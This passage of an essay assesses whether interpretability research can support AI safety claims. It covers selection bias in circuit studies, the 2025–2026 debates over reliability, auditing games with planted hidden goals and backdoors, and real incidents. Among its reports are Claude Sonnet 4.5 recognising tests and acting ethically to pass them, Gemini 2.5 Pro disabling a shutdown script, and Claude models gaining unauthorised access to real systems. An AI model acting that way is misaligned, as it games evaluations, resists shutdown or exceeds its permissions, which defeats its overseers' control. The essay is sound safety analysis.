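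These are demanding standards, and the circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. They are therefore real discoveries about GPT-2 small, even though they don't have all the properties of an ideal circuit. Passing the independence test is only tentative evidence, because a circuit passes if the researchers fail to detect a relationship, and they did not measure how often the test would miss one.

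Shi and colleagues tested famous circuits, so their results can't show how many behaviours have circuits of this quality. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* covers more tasks, 14 in all, but it too needed a reference circuit for each. Even studies of new tasks usually leave out tasks the model does badly. Rai and colleagues, for instance, restricted each model to tasks on which it was reasonably accurate.

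Other researchers have let a program choose the behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) grouped pieces of text by what happened inside Pythia-70M when it processed them, and treated each group as a behaviour. Their system then produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing a task first. This removes much of the screening for clearly defined tasks, but the researchers left evaluating the groups and their circuits as an open problem, so it is not known what share of the circuits are good explanations.

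*Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the connections behind a model's answer to a single question. Its tests include questions from nine categories of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The categories were selected at random, which leaves much less room for cherry-picking than there was in the choice of IOI. But the study measures whether a small set of connections can reproduce the model's answer, which is easier than explaining what those connections do. Estimating how often networks have clean circuits would require both a random choice of behaviours and a check that the resulting explanations are correct, and none of these studies combines the two.

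## What the examples support in claims about AI safety

People use interpretability research to support at least three kinds of claim about AI safety:

- An existence claim is that a model contains a certain mechanism, such as a feature that becomes active when the model recognises that someone is testing it.
- A coverage claim is that an explanation correctly predicts what the model will do on the inputs that matter for safety, including rare and unfamiliar ones.
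- An absence claim is that the model contains nothing dangerous of a certain kind, such as a mechanism for deceiving its developers.

The showcase examples are good evidence that researchers can show that a model contains a particular mechanism. They are weak evidence for claims that the known mechanisms account for most of what a model does, and they have almost no bearing on claims that a model lacks a particular mechanism.

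To support an existence claim, a researcher has to identify a mechanism, change it, and see the model's behaviour change as predicted. The swap from Texas to California did this, and the same kind of experiment would work on a feature for recognising tests. One example is enough if the finding also survives a comparison with explicit alternatives, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

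A coverage claim needs tests on inputs that were not used to develop the explanation and were chosen for their consequences. Among the showcase examples, only modular addition comes close to meeting this standard, because researchers could try every possible input. Nobody can do that with a language model, and ordinary text is a poor sample of the inputs that matter. testingthewaters points out that in 2021 Elhage and colleagues hoped reverse engineering would explain unexpected harmful behaviour, and perhaps even help people anticipate safety problems in future models. An explanation can do well on typical inputs and still fail to do this. The IOI circuits, for example, matched GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its mistakes.

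Absence is much harder to establish. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks of anyone who has looked for deception and found none: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" The answer depends on how often the search would miss a mechanism that was there. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that remains is:

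remaining chance = (0.1 × miss rate) ÷ (0.1 × miss rate + 0.9)

With a miss rate of 70%, the chance falls only from 10% to 7.2%. With a miss rate of 20% it falls to 2.2%, and with 1% to about 0.1%. The showcase examples don't provide a miss rate, because the researchers started from behaviours they already knew the models had.

### Why selection matters more for safety

Researchers can learn about a model's mechanisms from a few convenient examples, as Mendel learned how inheritance works from a few traits of the pea. Those examples are not enough to judge whether the model is safe, because the mechanisms that nobody has studied, being rare or hard to identify, may be the dangerous ones.

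The language model showcases involve behaviours that are easy to trigger and have a clear right answer that fits into a single word. Dangerous behaviour is likely to be rare, to depend on small contributions from many parts of the model, and to unfold over a long series of actions, and people may not know which inputs trigger it. In the hypothetical calculation about published circuits, selection made clean circuits look eight times as common as they were. Scientists can correct for that exaggeration, but anyone making a safety argument also has to consider the cases that were left out.

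An explanation can have a high average score and still miss a model's dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in 10,000, and an explanation correctly predicts its behaviour on 99.9% of inputs. The explanation is wrong on ten inputs in 10,000, and those could include every dangerous one.

All of this assumes that the model's internal workings are no harder to read when it behaves badly. A system that deliberately deceived people might also disguise its reasoning. Researchers did not face this problem when they studied how GPT-2 small picks a name.

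### The 2025 dispute over reliability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If a tool met that goal, finding no problems in a model would be real evidence that the model had none, although the tool would still miss some problems.

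Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published his essay soon afterwards. He first presented it as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. In a later correction, he said that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make this claim and that he had once believed it himself.

Nanda was answering the argument that people should look inside AI systems because a sufficiently capable deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would probably be much harder. He agrees that tests of outward behaviour have deep flaws. For example, models can already detect when someone is evaluating them. But he thinks that people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors of the best available tools also prevent very confident conclusions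 from interpretability, and he doesn't think these problems are any easier to solve than those of behavioural tests.

He still wanted interpretability research to continue. He proposed using it as one of several imperfect safeguards, because examining a model's internals may catch problems that other methods miss. His pessimism was about current research methods, and he said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

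Readers on LessWrong suggested ways around the problem of proving absence. One argued that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, without the remaining 0.1%. Another agreed in principle but said that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Variengien's retest of the name circuit gave results in that range.

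A third reader thought that researchers might not need to prove the absence of deception. On this view, a nearly aligned AI will either help people align its successors or hide its remaining flaws and pass them on, so researchers would only need to know whether deception was rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. That question is easier, but detected deception could also fall because newer models were better at hiding it. The reader acknowledged that the argument depended on further assumptions, and that the question could become very hard if they were false.

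### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a more sweeping criticism in the article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published on 15 May. They called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and argued that the field should receive fewer resources.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas a person can only work with a short explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and they think it will tend to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule works, which are often where the risks arise.

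Some interpretability methods have given disappointing results. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a convincing pattern. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to very different sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, but the parts the team identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

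The BERT and Chinchilla cases are good evidence against coverage claims, but weaker evidence against existence claims, because the Chinchilla team did find parts that were involved in the task. Hendrycks and Hiscott picked out failures, while the showcases were chosen as successes, so neither set can establish how often interpretability works.

The compression argument has a similar limit. It rules out a short explanation of everything a model does, but a researcher can identify one dangerous mechanism without explaining the rest. The argument is a much stronger objection to claims that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because the danger could be in the part that an explanation leaves out.

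Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the underlying circuits. One reader replied that this approach also relies on assumptions, such as that a concept corresponds to a stable direction, and that these may fail in ambiguous situations where people most need an explanation.

Another reader questioned the contrast between the two approaches, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. The reader found 15 features in one layer, and removing any one of 13 of them barely changed the model's predictions. The reader also found five groups of features that tended to be active together, and three of these groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. The reader had reached something like representation engineering by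 starting from individual features.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By September 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. On 1 December, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Four of the eight (Nanda, Conmy, Chughtai and McDougall) had worked on modular addition or the name circuit, so the reassessment came partly from people who had helped create the showcases.

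Their two main reasons were that progress towards complete explanations had disappointed them and that newer models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. Most existing techniques worked poorly on these behaviours, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many actions. The obstacles included self-repair, as when backup heads in GPT-2 small appear to compensate for disabled ones.

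The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for problems researchers expect to face later. It recommends trying the simplest method first. It does not consider toy models or very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, useful by default, because researchers who study them can too easily end up explaining quirks that don't generalise. Such projects can still be worthwhile, but they need a more convincing connection to a safety problem.

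Sparse autoencoders were the team's main example of research without proxy tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. It did not know how much error was acceptable or how much a given improvement mattered.

Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The DeepMind team had expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of which people and places it has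 learned facts about. If researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks it is better to build a dataset for it.

The team's best case for partial understanding came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations) for this awareness of being tested. When the researchers subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

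Here an existence claim was enough to refute a reassuring claim of absence. The researchers only had to show that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests and that this affected the results, not explain how it recognised them. But the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% is not an upper limit on its misbehaviour. The vector also came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

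Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its written reasoning and test changes to the prompt, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. DeepMind researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

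Hendrycks criticised the announcement, saying the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Another commenter objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they expect plenty of it to happen anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

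A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), argues that the new standard has its own selection effect. If researchers keep only methods that beat simple alternatives, the work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". The warning is fair for anyone who wants coverage, because a method can improve a score on a proxy task without helping people predict what a model will do elsewhere. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

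### Auditing models with planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers try to discover it. This is a stricter test than most showcases because the investigators can't choose the behaviour and don't know the answer in advance, and the first group can check their conclusions.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Because these teams had several kinds of evidence, their success does not show how much interpretability contributed.

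Later work made more direct comparisons with other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described a tool built from two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations accurately and does not directly reward truthful or easily understood descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued.

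On an automated benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with this tool did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This matters because searching that data can reveal a planted goal without any understanding of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. The checks were important given the objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool might describe thoughts the model never had.

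To support a claim that a model lacks some behaviour, researchers need to know how often auditors miss behaviours that are present. They could estimate this rate with auditing games, by planting many different behaviours and recording how many the auditors find. Very high reliability would still be hard to demonstrate. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one planted behaviour in 1,000, auditors would have to find about 3,000 in a row, compared with 59 for a miss rate below one in 20.

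Even then, the result would apply only to behaviours like the planted ones. A goal that researchers added by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training, and the games' designers can plant only dangers they have thought of.

### Neurons against trained classifiers

Another way to test interpretability tools is to compare them with ordinary ones on the same task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) did this with the neurons of open models. For each kind of harmful text, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose suitable neurons based on the passages that made each neuron fire most strongly, automated descriptions of it, and what the J-lens showed about its output. Choosing them required no labelled examples or extra training.

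The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. When good labelled examples of a danger exist, a trained classifier is therefore probably the better detector. Neurons are more promising for dangers that nobody has collected examples of, though someone still has to decide which concept to look for.

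Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some of these models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, but it requires the original model, which limits what it can reveal about dangers that existed before fine-tuning.

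Shone and Dunlap's last case study looked at models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such a model does badly on questions about the subject, so a developer might conclude that the knowledge is gone. They found that most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. As with Sonnet 4.5, evidence from inside the model undermined a reassuring test result. Interpretability is much better suited to showing that knowledge remains than to proving that it is gone, because finding a single hidden fact is enough to disprove the claim that it is gone.

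### Investigating real incidents

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a change similar to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

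One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Reading it was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, as the two-hop and three-hop recall tests also showed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

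The other main reason is that models have caused real incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately let Claude Mythos 5 use the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions.

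Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also identified two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers can use interpretability to test a specific explanation, such as that the model believed the systems it attacked were part of a simulation.

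Compared with showcase examples, these incidents are a much better test of whether interpretability works when people need it, because nobody chose them for being easy to explain. An investigator faced with a long, messy attack on a real computer system can't replace it with a simpler example, such as a sentence about Mary and John. If researchers reported how many incidents they tried to explain and how many they could, the success rate wouldn't be biased towards tidy tasks.

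But incidents are also a selected sample, because investigators can examine only the ones that somebody noticed. Explaining every known incident would be good evidence that researchers can find the causes of failures they know about, but it would not show how many failures they had missed.
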